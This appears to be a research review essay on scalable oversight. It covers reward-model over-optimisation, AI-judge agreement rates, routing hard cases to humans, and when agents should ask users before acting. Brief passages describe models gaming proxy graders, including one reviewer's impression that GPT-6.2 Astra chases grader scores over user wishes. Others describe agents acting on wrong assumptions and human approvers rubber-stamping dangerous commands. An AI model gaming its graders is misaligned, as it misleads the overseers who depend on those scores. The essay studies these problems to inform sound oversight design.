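This judge is right about 99.9% of answers, yet the model does worse when it chooses from 1,000 answers than when it has only one. Researchers call this *over-optimisation*. Beyond some point, searching harder for a high proxy score keeps raising that score while true quality falls.

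Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They let a large reward model play the part of the person and trained smaller reward models on its answers, which meant they could always look up the "true" score. When a language model submitted the best of n answers according to a smaller reward model, its gain in true score followed

gain = d · (α − β · d)

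Here d is the square root of the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the chosen answers have moved from what the model would normally write. The values of α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to zero at twice that distance. Reward models that were larger or trained on more comparisons generally allowed more improvement before the decline.

Developers usually penalize the language model for moving too far from the original model, which limits this decline. In the standard objective that Liu and colleagues describe, the penalty is τ times the KL divergence, and a high τ also limits how much the model can improve. The penalty doesn't correct the reward model's mistakes, so developers still need new evaluations of what the language model now writes.

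A model's own answers can also serve as the proxy. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 language models on maths problems without an answer key. The model attempted each problem several times, and the training program treated its most common answer as correct. Performance improved at first and then fell rapidly. The majority answers had become steadily less accurate before the fall, because training on a wrong answer made the model give it more often. When the researchers left the wrong majority answers out of training, performance stayed stable, so those answers were the main cause of the collapse.

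Current products show signs of the same problem. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will rate highly, which might not be what the user wants. This is one reviewer's impression and not a measurement.

### How often AI judges agree with people

AI labels have been much cheaper than human ones for years. *Large Language Models in the Task of Automatic Validation of Text Classifier* (2025) cites an experiment in which GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, cost about a twentieth as much as hired annotators and produced better labels on four of five types of task. The accuracy of AI labels depends on what the judge has to decide much more than their cost does.

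*Knowing Before Saying* (2025) compared GPT-4o mini with master's students, paid €16 an hour, at marking another model's answers to maths and reasoning questions against reference answers. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with people on two sets of preferences, one about an AI assistant's replies and the other about summaries of online posts. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked AI models which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer.

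| Judgement | AI judge | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Is this answer correct, given the reference? | GPT-4o mini | 91–95% |
| Which summary is better? | GPT-4o | 79% |
| Which reply is better? | GPT-4o | 75% |
| Which research proposal is better? | Claude Fable 5 | 60% |

Random guessing would score 50% on the last three. The strongest model has the lowest score, so the difficulty of the judgement must account for most of the difference.

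A rough calculation shows when a low price makes up for a low agreement rate. If an AI judge's disagreements with people were random, replacing one human answer to a close comparison would take about 1/(2a − 1)² AI answers, where a is the agreement rate. That is about 4 answers at 75% agreement and 25 at 60%. If each AI answer costs a twentieth as much as a human one, 4 AI answers cost a fifth as much as one human answer, but 25 cost more. Many of the disagreements are systematic, so even this calculation is too favourable to the AI judge.

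Human mistakes can also cause low agreement. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), language models and crowdworkers who had passed a qualification task marked specific passages of text, such as those containing errors. The AI marks that the researchers considered correct overlapped with the crowdworkers' marks by only 24%. The researchers then checked a sample of 108 human marks and considered just 45.3% of them correct, about the same as for the AI models. A developer who used the crowdworkers' marks to measure an AI judge's accuracy would have counted many of the crowdworkers' mistakes as the judge's.

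### Sending the hard cases to a person

A developer doesn't have to choose one kind of judge for everything. If an AI model labels every case and people check a fraction f of them, the average price of a label is

price of an AI label + f × price of a human label

If an AI label costs a twentieth as much as a human label, having the AI label every case and people check 6% of them costs 11% as much as using human labels throughout. It is hard to know which 6% people should check.

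Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues find them by looking for labels that don't fit the general pattern:

1. GPT-4o compares the two answers in every pair, following a short description of what the user wants.
2. The developers train a reward model on those labels.
3. For each pair, they take the reward model's score for GPT-4o's winner and subtract its score for the loser. They rank the pairs by this difference.
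4. They keep the labels at the top of the ranking, where the reward model strongly agrees with GPT-4o. At the very bottom it strongly disagrees, and they reverse those labels without asking anyone.
5. People judge pairs from the low end of the ranking, starting next to the reversed ones.
6. The developers train a new reward model on the human answers and the most reliable AI labels, then return to step 3. They repeat each human answer several times in the training data so that the far more numerous easy cases don't drown it out.

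On the assistant's replies, the targeted scheme raised agreement with human preferences from 74.7% to 89.6%, with people judging only 6% of the pairs. On the summaries, agreement rose from 78.8% to 88.0%, with people judging 7%. Having people judge the same number of randomly chosen pairs brought little improvement. Each human answer raised accuracy 15.9 times as much under the targeted scheme as under random selection on the replies, and 5.3 times as much on the summaries.

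Xu and colleagues also ran the procedure with no human answers. After five rounds of retraining, agreement on the replies had risen only from 75.0% to 75.7%, because more computing couldn't supply the information that GPT-4o lacked.

They then used the labels to fine-tune language models. On the replies, the model trained on the mixed labels beat its starting version in 58.1% of comparisons, compared with 55.7% for one trained entirely on human labels and 49.2% for one trained on GPT-4o's. Xu and colleagues suggest that their method did better than human labels because it discards noisy ones. But another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judged these comparisons, so human judges might have reached different results.

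The 11% figure is also correct only if a hard case costs the same as an average one. If people take three times as long over the hard cases, the figure rises to 23%.

Other schemes use different signs that a case is hard. *Keeping Humans in the Loop* recommends sending a person the cases in which repeated AI labels differ, which would be about 15% of all cases. A developer could instead ask the model how confident it is, but *Large Language Models in the Task of Automatic Validation of Text Classifier* warns that these estimates can be unreliable. *From Selection to Generation* (2025), a survey, describes a system in which a separate verifier assesses each AI label and people redo some of the poor ones.

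In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), people and AI models labelled everything independently, and an expert reviewed the cases where they disagreed. This saved only the expert's time, but the models caught things that people had missed. The annotators saw the models' labels only after making their own, because people tend to lean towards an answer they have already seen.

A model can also filter items before people judge them. For *DepreSym* (2023), assessors read 21,580 sentences to find those relevant to symptoms of depression. The researchers calculated that if GPT-4 had first removed the sentences it labeled irrelevant, each assessor would have read about 15,000 fewer and saved 49 of 70 hours. However, no one would have seen any relevant sentences that GPT-4 removed by mistake.

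Any scheme that looks for signs of doubt will miss errors the model makes consistently. Suppose an AI judge labels each of 1,000 texts several times, never changes its label on 850 of them, and gets 4% of those 850 wrong. If people check only the other 150, they miss 34 errors. Checking 100 of the 850 at random should turn up about four, enough to reveal the problem. Xu and colleagues include a check of this kind, but on fewer than 0.1% of pairs.

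The expensive judge can also be a model. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) use a reward model for most cases and a large language model for the uncertain ones. The large language model performs better on unfamiliar inputs but costs much more to run. Using it only for uncertain cases reduces computing costs but doesn't remove any bias that both models share.

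### Who writes the answer key?

A program that scores an agent's answers usually needs something to check them against, such as the correct answer to a maths problem or a set of tests for a coding task. Proof checkers such as Lean are an exception because they can verify a proof without a reference proof, but somebody still has to state the theorem correctly.

Wang, Lu and colleagues studied which reference answers a developer should buy when it can't afford all of them. Their method relies on a training procedure that gives each attempt at a problem a reward of 1 if it matches the reference answer and 0 if it doesn't. The program subtracts the average reward for that problem from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation. It then makes attempts with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely.

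Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times, answering 12 five times and 15 three times. If the program treats the majority answer as correct, each 12 gets a score of +0.77 and each 15 gets −1.29. If the correct answer is 15, those scores should have been −0.77 and +1.29, so the model learns the opposite of what it should. If the correct answer is 20, which the model never gave, every attempt should have received zero, and the error is less harmful. Wang and colleagues measure the harm as the distance between the lists of assigned and correct scores, which is 5.7 in the first case and 2.8 in the second.

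A developer can't calculate this distance before buying the reference answer, so they estimate it. One small classifier predicts whether the majority answer is right, using the spread of answers, their length and the model's internal state. Another predicts how harmful the majority answer would be if it were wrong. The developer then keeps the majority answers that are most likely to be right, buys reference answers where the expected harm is greatest, and drops the remaining problems.

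The table shows average scores on six sets of maths problems, with reference answers for none, 20% or all of the training problems. The columns for 20% compare choosing those training problems at random with using the classifiers to choose them.

| Model | Before training | None | 20%, random | 20%, classifiers | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 14.9 | 23.2 | 22.9 | 25.7 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 14.7 | 32.0 | 32.2 | 37.1 | 41.1 |
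| Qwen3 8B | 25.4 | 36.5 | 35.5 | 43.6 | 44.6 |

The classifiers closed between 55% and 88% of the gap between having no reference answers and having all of them, while buying reference answers at random closed almost none of it. At $100 per reference answer, the price Zhu and Kang assumed, a developer would pay $20,000 per 1,000 problems instead of $100,000.

The comparison makes buying answers at random look worse than it is, because that method also trained on the majority answer to every other problem, including the wrong ones. It did better when it trained only on the answers it had bought. Wang and colleagues also tested a method that was given the exact list of the most harmful majority answers. It bought answers to those problems and trained on the majority answer for the rest. On the largest model it scored 39.5, well below the classifiers' 43.6. Much of the gain therefore seems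 to come from discarding unreliable majority answers.

### Where AI judges are still weak

Research proposals have no answer key, and people disagree about them. To build their test, Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, write 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them read each proposal, discussed it in pairs and then revised their scores.

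Before the discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of researchers outside the pair only 53% of the time. After discussion, preferences held with strong confidence matched 68% of the time. Baig and colleagues kept only confident preferences with a gap of at least two points, and limited how often any one proposal could appear. They estimate that another researcher would agree with the remaining 92 comparisons 77% of the time.

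By their timetable, the scoring and discussion took about 90 hours of expert time, or almost an hour for each comparison they kept.

The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time at its highest reasoning setting and 48% at its lowest. Nearly all the other models' scores were statistically indistinguishable from chance. Because the test had so few comparisons, each score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

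Some of the errors are easy to cancel. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by as much as 25 percentage points, so Baig and colleagues averaged over both orders. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 comparisons between proposals that answered different questions, and its overall score of 60% implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 where both answered the same question. Asking the model again would not fix this error, but hiding the original question raised the models' accuracy on those 18 by 17 points.

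In the online discussion of *TASTE*, a reader objected that the researchers had talked to each other before settling on their answers and the models had not. One of the researchers behind the test agreed that a fairer conclusion would be that models do worse than pairs of people after a discussion. The 53% figure doesn't show that a lone researcher would do no better than Fable 5, because it includes many close calls that the final test leaves out. Another reader pointed out that about ten minutes per proposal is too little for a considered opinion, and that the models had little time to think and no web access. More effort on both sides might widen or narrow the gap.

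### Is human feedback still the bottleneck?

The strongest evidence that a model's judgment can replace a person's comes from tasks where results can be scored. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models design experiments, using eight open-ended problems typical of advanced AI research. The model under test chose each experiment and interpreted the result, while a separate AI agent wrote the code. The best human expert on each task needed 2.3 times as much computing as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). A run by the model cost about one-thirtieth as much as an expert's. The models' computing efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but their final scores have improved much more slowly.

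The results of *TasteVal* and *TASTE* are compatible because a model can learn from an experiment's measured outcome, whereas a proposal has to be judged before anyone has tried it. In August 2026, AI agents at Anthropic reduced ten measurable failures, such as deception, in small open models, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Anthropic chose these failures partly because public benchmarks exist for many of them, so the agents' success did not depend on fallible human judgement. If developers can measure enough of what they want in this way, and routing cuts the remaining human judgements to 6%, they will need few people to evaluate individual outputs.

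People still have to create the scores. Sherburn needed eight new problems and 24 human experts to establish what a good result was, and is keeping the problems secret so that future models can't train on them. The problems were also fixed in advance, so the test didn't cover deciding which problem is worth solving. AI judges need expert help as well. In *TASTE*, most models did worse without the scoring guide the human researchers used. When the models saw examples of past judgements, they often learned crude rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked.

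Mercor's rapid growth suggests the same, although it could reflect more AI development and doesn't show that each model needs as many human judgements as before. But a developer can pay more for fewer judgements. Replacing 100,000 quick comparisons at 6 cents each with 6,000 expert judgements at $10 each cuts the number of judgements by 94% but raises the bill from $6,000 to $60,000.

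## When should an agent ask before it acts?

An expert's feedback on finished work can improve only the agent's later decisions. That is enough for a lane change that a self-driving car will repeat many times, but not for an action the agent can't undo, such as deleting the only copy of a file. An agent may also need to ask first because it doesn't know what the person wants. If a user tells an assistant to book "the usual room" and two rooms fit that description, a low score afterwards shows that the assistant guessed wrong, but the user still has the wrong room.

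### Act, ask or do nothing

Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, set out a rule for this choice using LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's email program Outlook. When a user opens a message, LookOut estimates the probability p that they want to schedule a meeting, based on a classifier that learned from about 1,000 emails. It can then create the appointment, ask whether to create it, or do nothing. Each option has one value if the user wants the appointment and another if they don't:

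expected value = p · (value if wanted) + (1 − p) · (value if not wanted)

LookOut picks the option with the highest expected value. Suppose a correct appointment saves the user 2 minutes, an unwanted one wastes 10 minutes because colleagues receive the invitation, and answering a question takes 30 seconds. If p is the probability that the user wants the appointment, and the user always answers correctly, then acting is worth 2p − 10(1 − p) minutes, asking is worth 2p − 0.5 minutes, and doing nothing is worth 0.

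| Confidence p | Act | Ask | Do nothing | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −8.8 | −0.3 | 0 | Do nothing |
| 50% | −4.0 | 0.5 | 0 | Ask |
| 90% | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0 | Ask |
| 98% | 1.8 | 1.5 | 0 | Act |

Asking beats acting when the harm it can be expected to prevent, 10(1 − p), is more than the half-minute interruption. This is true below 95% confidence. Asking beats doing nothing above 25%. For a benefit B, a harm H and an interruption cost k, the agent should ask when

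k/B < p < 1 − k/H

If LookOut couldn't ask, it should act when the probability that the user wants it to is above 83%. If answering a question took the user more than 1 minute 40 seconds, asking would never be the best option.

When the harm is 1,000 minutes instead of 10, the upper limit rises to 99.95%. An agent that can't undo its action should therefore ask unless it is almost certain, and its confidence has to be accurate. If it believes it is 99.99% likely to be right but is actually 99% likely, it will act without asking, which saves the user half a minute but has an expected loss of 10 minutes.

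Horvitz points out that these values change with the situation. An unwanted action is worse when the user is concentrating on something else, and a missed opportunity to help is worse when they are in a hurry. LookOut also waits before offering help, and waits longer after a long message so the user has time to read it. Sometimes it can avoid asking by doing less. If it can't work out the day of a meeting, it opens the calendar at the most likely week and lets the user choose.

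### Learning from a mentor without risking disaster

An agent in an unfamiliar situation may not know how harmful a mistake would be. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that can ask a mentor, who shows it what they would do. Every step carries some risk of catastrophe, meaning harm that nobody can repair. If μₜ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at step t, the agent tries to maximise

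μ₁ · μ₂ · … · μ_T

An agent with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step has a 37% chance of avoiding it for 1,000 steps, and less than a 0.01% chance for 10,000. The total risk across all steps therefore has to be low, not just the average risk per step. The agent never observes μₜ, because people can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

The theory makes two main assumptions. The first, *local generalisation*, is that the mentor's action in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one. If a doctor has decided how to treat a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, the same decision is probably safe for a 3.1 mm spot. The second assumption is that the mentor follows a policy from a known set that an ordinary algorithm could learn if mistakes were harmless.

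Without the second assumption, the agent must either keep asking at a steady rate or face near-certain catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections and sets the right action in each one independently, so the agent learns nothing about the other sections from an answer in one. With 10,000 sections, a million steps and 1,000 questions, the agent has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. In this construction, a wrong guess has, on average, about a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing catastrophe. The agent makes about 450,000 wrong guesses, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is less than 1 in 50,000.

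When both assumptions hold, the agent can do much better by following these steps:

1. It keeps a weighted list of policies that the mentor might be using, and picks one according to the weights.
2. Occasionally, at random, it asks the mentor and reduces the weight of every policy that would have done something else.
3. Before acting, it looks for a similar situation in which the mentor took the action it is about to take.
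4. If it finds none that is close enough, it asks and copies the mentor.

The first two steps limit how many mistakes the agent makes. The other two limit the damage from each mistake, because the agent acts alone only when the mentor has done the same thing in similar circumstances. Plaut and colleagues prove that, as the task gets longer, the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's, and the fraction of time steps on which it asks for help approaches zero.

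The share of steps on which the agent asks may fall very slowly. If n numbers describe each situation, the first algorithm needs on the order of T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) questions over T steps. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) reduced this to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), with a slightly weaker guarantee against catastrophe. The table shows the share of steps on which the later algorithm would ask, ignoring constants.

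| Numbers describing a situation | 10,000 steps | 1 million steps | 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 22% | 10% | 3% |
| 10 | 66% | 53% | 39% |

If each situation is described by ten numbers, the task would have to be about four million times longer to halve the rate of asking, and a car's cameras produce far more than ten numbers. The agent also has to measure perfectly how similar two situations are, which no existing method can do. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use and suggest that records of earlier decisions could spare the mentor many questions.

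The 2025 paper also extends the guarantee from avoiding catastrophe to collecting reward in an MDP. Many earlier guarantees compare the agent with the best policy starting from the agent's current state. By that measure, a car that crashes on its first day can count as doing well, because no policy could do better after the crash. Plaut and colleagues start the agent and the mentor in the same state and compare their total rewards, so the car's shortfall includes the reward the mentor goes on to collect. They prove that this shortfall and the number of questions both grow more slowly than T.

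The guarantee is only as good as the mentor, so a reckless mentor would produce a reckless agent. It also doesn't account for the burden of asking questions. An agent that assumes the worst about rewards it has never seen needs no mentor, but it may give up good options that a mentor could have shown it.

### Asking for information instead of a decision

A mentor's answer replaces the agent's decision. Likewise, in *learning to defer*, a model passes difficult cases to an expert who decides alone. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can waste information. Suppose a patient has one of four equally likely conditions, and identifying it takes both a vital sign and a fact from the patient's history. The model has only the vital sign and the doctor has only the history. Each can rule out two conditions and is right half the time, so no rule for choosing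 between them can do better than 50%, whereas a model that asks the doctor for the missing fact is always right.

Their alternative, *learning to ask*, trains one model that works alone and another that also receives the expert's input. If the expert can help with at most 20% of cases, the best rule is to ask about the 20% where that input would most reduce the expected error.

Pugnana and colleagues tested this on about 4,400 chest X-rays, each of which at least three physicians had checked for four conditions. When a simulated expert said only whether the patient was healthy, learning to ask did no better than learning to defer. When the input was the share of physicians who had reported each condition, accuracy improved by up to about 5%. But the model could ask about 90% of the images in that case, and each answer combined several physicians' opinions. The result is therefore much stronger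 evidence that richer answers help than that asking saves doctors' time.

Penalizing questions during training also helped. One version of the method relied so heavily on the expert that the model working alone learned poorly. With a penalty of 0.2 per question, compared with 1 for a wrong diagnosis, accuracy rose by about 16% when the model could ask about only 10% of images.

### Asking when progress stalls

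An agent that is still learning can use its own progress to decide when to ask for help. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H (2025) propose a rule for this, called SPARQ, in *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. The agent asks for help when its performance has dropped by more than a set amount or hasn't improved for a set number of steps, as long as it has questions left in its budget and has waited long enough since the last one. The answer is an action, which the agent carries out in place of its own.

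In the SPARQ experiment, a simulated robot arm learned to pick up a cube over 50,000 steps. The returns below include a penalty of 0.05 per question.

| Rule | Success rate | Share of question budget used | Return after question costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 61% | 0% | 91.1 |
| Ask at random | 100% | 12.6% | 196.6 |
| SPARQ | 100% | 13.2% | 192.4 |
| Always ask | 100% | 26.6% | 198.4 |

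SPARQ and random asking both used half as many questions as constant asking, but random asking had a slightly higher return. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H explain that the task was so simple that a question was useful at almost any moment. They still prefer SPARQ because it spaces its questions more evenly, which might tire a supervisor less, but they didn't test this on people. SPARQ's rule is also poorly suited to irreversible actions, because performance usually drops only after something has gone wrong.

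### How often do language-model agents ask?

Language model agents now operate computers and write software, often from incomplete instructions. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three models on 100 office tasks with missing information and gave them a tool for asking the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The first question came on average 43% of the way through GPT-5.2's actions and 50% of the way through Claude's, so an agent may have done half the job on a wrong assumption before it asked.

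Newer models don't necessarily ask more. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested computer-using agents on requests from simulated users who sometimes left out requirements. The omissions were concentrated in tasks that involved finding information, but only GPT-6 Astra (23%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (12%) asked about more than 5% of those tasks. Of the 609 questions the models asked in total, only 24% were about something the user had left out, while 53% were about something the user had already stated.

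Agents may not notice that they are missing information. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) tested some agents on putting an object in one of several boxes after removing the rule for choosing between them. The agents could ask for the rule, but some picked the wrong box without asking.

In real use, people can also tell the agent when they want it to check. On *PersonaCUABench*'s action tasks, agents asked in 78% of cases where the user wanted to review the action first and 16% of cases where the user told them to go ahead. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 500,000 sessions with its programming agent, Claude Code, and found that the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. When Claude stopped on its own, it did so to offer a choice between approaches 35% of the time, to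 clarify a vague request 13% of the time and to get approval 11% of the time. Anthropic trains Claude to ask about ambiguous tasks, but notes that these figures don't show whether it stops at the right moments.

### Does asking improve the results?

*AM-Bench* (2026) used matching runs with complete instructions to estimate how much agents would gain from the information they requested. Success rose by about 15 percentage points when the goal was unclear and by about 8 when only the context was unclear. Clarification did much less to stop agents from breaking constraints, so it may help an agent finish a task without making the agent much safer.

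These estimates depend on the agent getting good answers. On *PersonaCUABench*, agents asked more often on harder tasks, so a fair test has to compare attempts at the same task. In that comparison, asking was associated with better results for four models and worse results for five. The simulated users partly caused the worse results, since 9% of their answers contradicted the task. Agents that received a contradictory answer scored 0.14 on average, compared with 0.29 for those that didn't.

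The quality of the question matters too. In *LHAW* (2026), a language model reviewed the questions agents asked during long tasks. GPT-5.2 asked for unnecessary clarification in 38% of the trials where it asked anything, while Gemini models asked for too little in 31%. Across all models, the rate of asking for too little rose from 26% to 48% in failed trials.

For programming tasks, *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that asking more questions often didn't improve results or even made them worse. The researchers trained a model to ask only questions that were relevant to the task and that the user could answer. The model matched GPT-5's success rate of about 37% while asking an average of 3.0 questions, compared with GPT-5's 5.1.

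### Why training on success can discourage questions

Many agents learn from a reward of 1 for completing a task and 0 for failing. Under this reward, a harmful mistake is no worse than doing nothing, so H is zero in the rule for asking. A question such as "Shall I create this appointment?" can then only lower the reward, because it only helps by preventing unwanted actions.

An open question, such as "Which room do you mean?", can still be worth asking because the answer helps the agent succeed. With the earlier figures, asking is worth 1.5 minutes (2 − 0.5) if the answer always leads to the right action. An agent that counts the 10-minute harm of a wrong action should ask when its confidence is below 96%, but one that counts only success should ask below 75%. Training only on success therefore teaches the agent to guess between 75% and 96%, when it should ask. If nobody answers its questions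 during training, it learns not to ask at all.

An agent may learn to pester real users if it trains with a simulated user who answers every question and it is never penalized for asking. The training reward has to account for both the harm from a wrong action and the burden of an interruption.

Agents can learn to tell vague requests from clear ones. *CLEAT* (2026) trained an agent to estimate the value of clarification. The agent asked before answering 86% of vague instructions and was right about whether a question was needed 84% of the time. Methods with similar rates of asking could differ substantially in accuracy, so a high rate doesn't prove that an agent can tell when a question is needed.

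### When people stop reading the requests

The basic rule assumes that the user reads each question and answers it correctly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission to run a command. Most of these commands are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

A controlled test gives stronger evidence. Anthropic had an outside company recruit 1,053 paid testers and replace one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also published the results to justify replacing most permission requests with an automated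 check.

Inattention changes when a question is worth asking. If the person approves every correct action but catches only a fraction d of the wrong ones, asking beats acting when

(1 − p) · d · H > k

In the appointment example, asking is never the best option, whatever the agent's confidence, unless the person catches more than 30% of the mistakes. A permission request may take 3 seconds to answer instead of 30, which lowers this threshold to 3%. Even a tired reviewer can then be worth asking, though they would still let about 95% of the dangerous commands through.

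Frequent prompts can also make answers less informative, even if the prompts don't tire people. In *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026), 44 people sorted crates beside a robot in virtual reality and rated whether it kept enough distance. Some saw a prompt after every third crate, while others gave feedback whenever they chose. The prompts drew more ratings (9.2 per person compared with 5.2), but 93% of them were positive, compared with 78% of the voluntary ones. The voluntary ratings were a much better reflection of how safe people felt. Reported mental effort did not clearly differ between the groups. Coroiu and colleagues suggest that people may have answered positively because the prompt appeared just as the robot finished a delivery.

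People do pay attention to some requests. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them before starting work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic found that experienced users let Claude run without approving each action in more than 40% of sessions, while new users did so in about 20%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9% of turns versus 5% for new users.

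Interrupting an agent works only if the person can still undo the damage. In a separate sample of nearly a million actions by agents running on Claude, about 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. An agent that could recognise those actions could ask before each one and would need to ask only about once every 125 actions.
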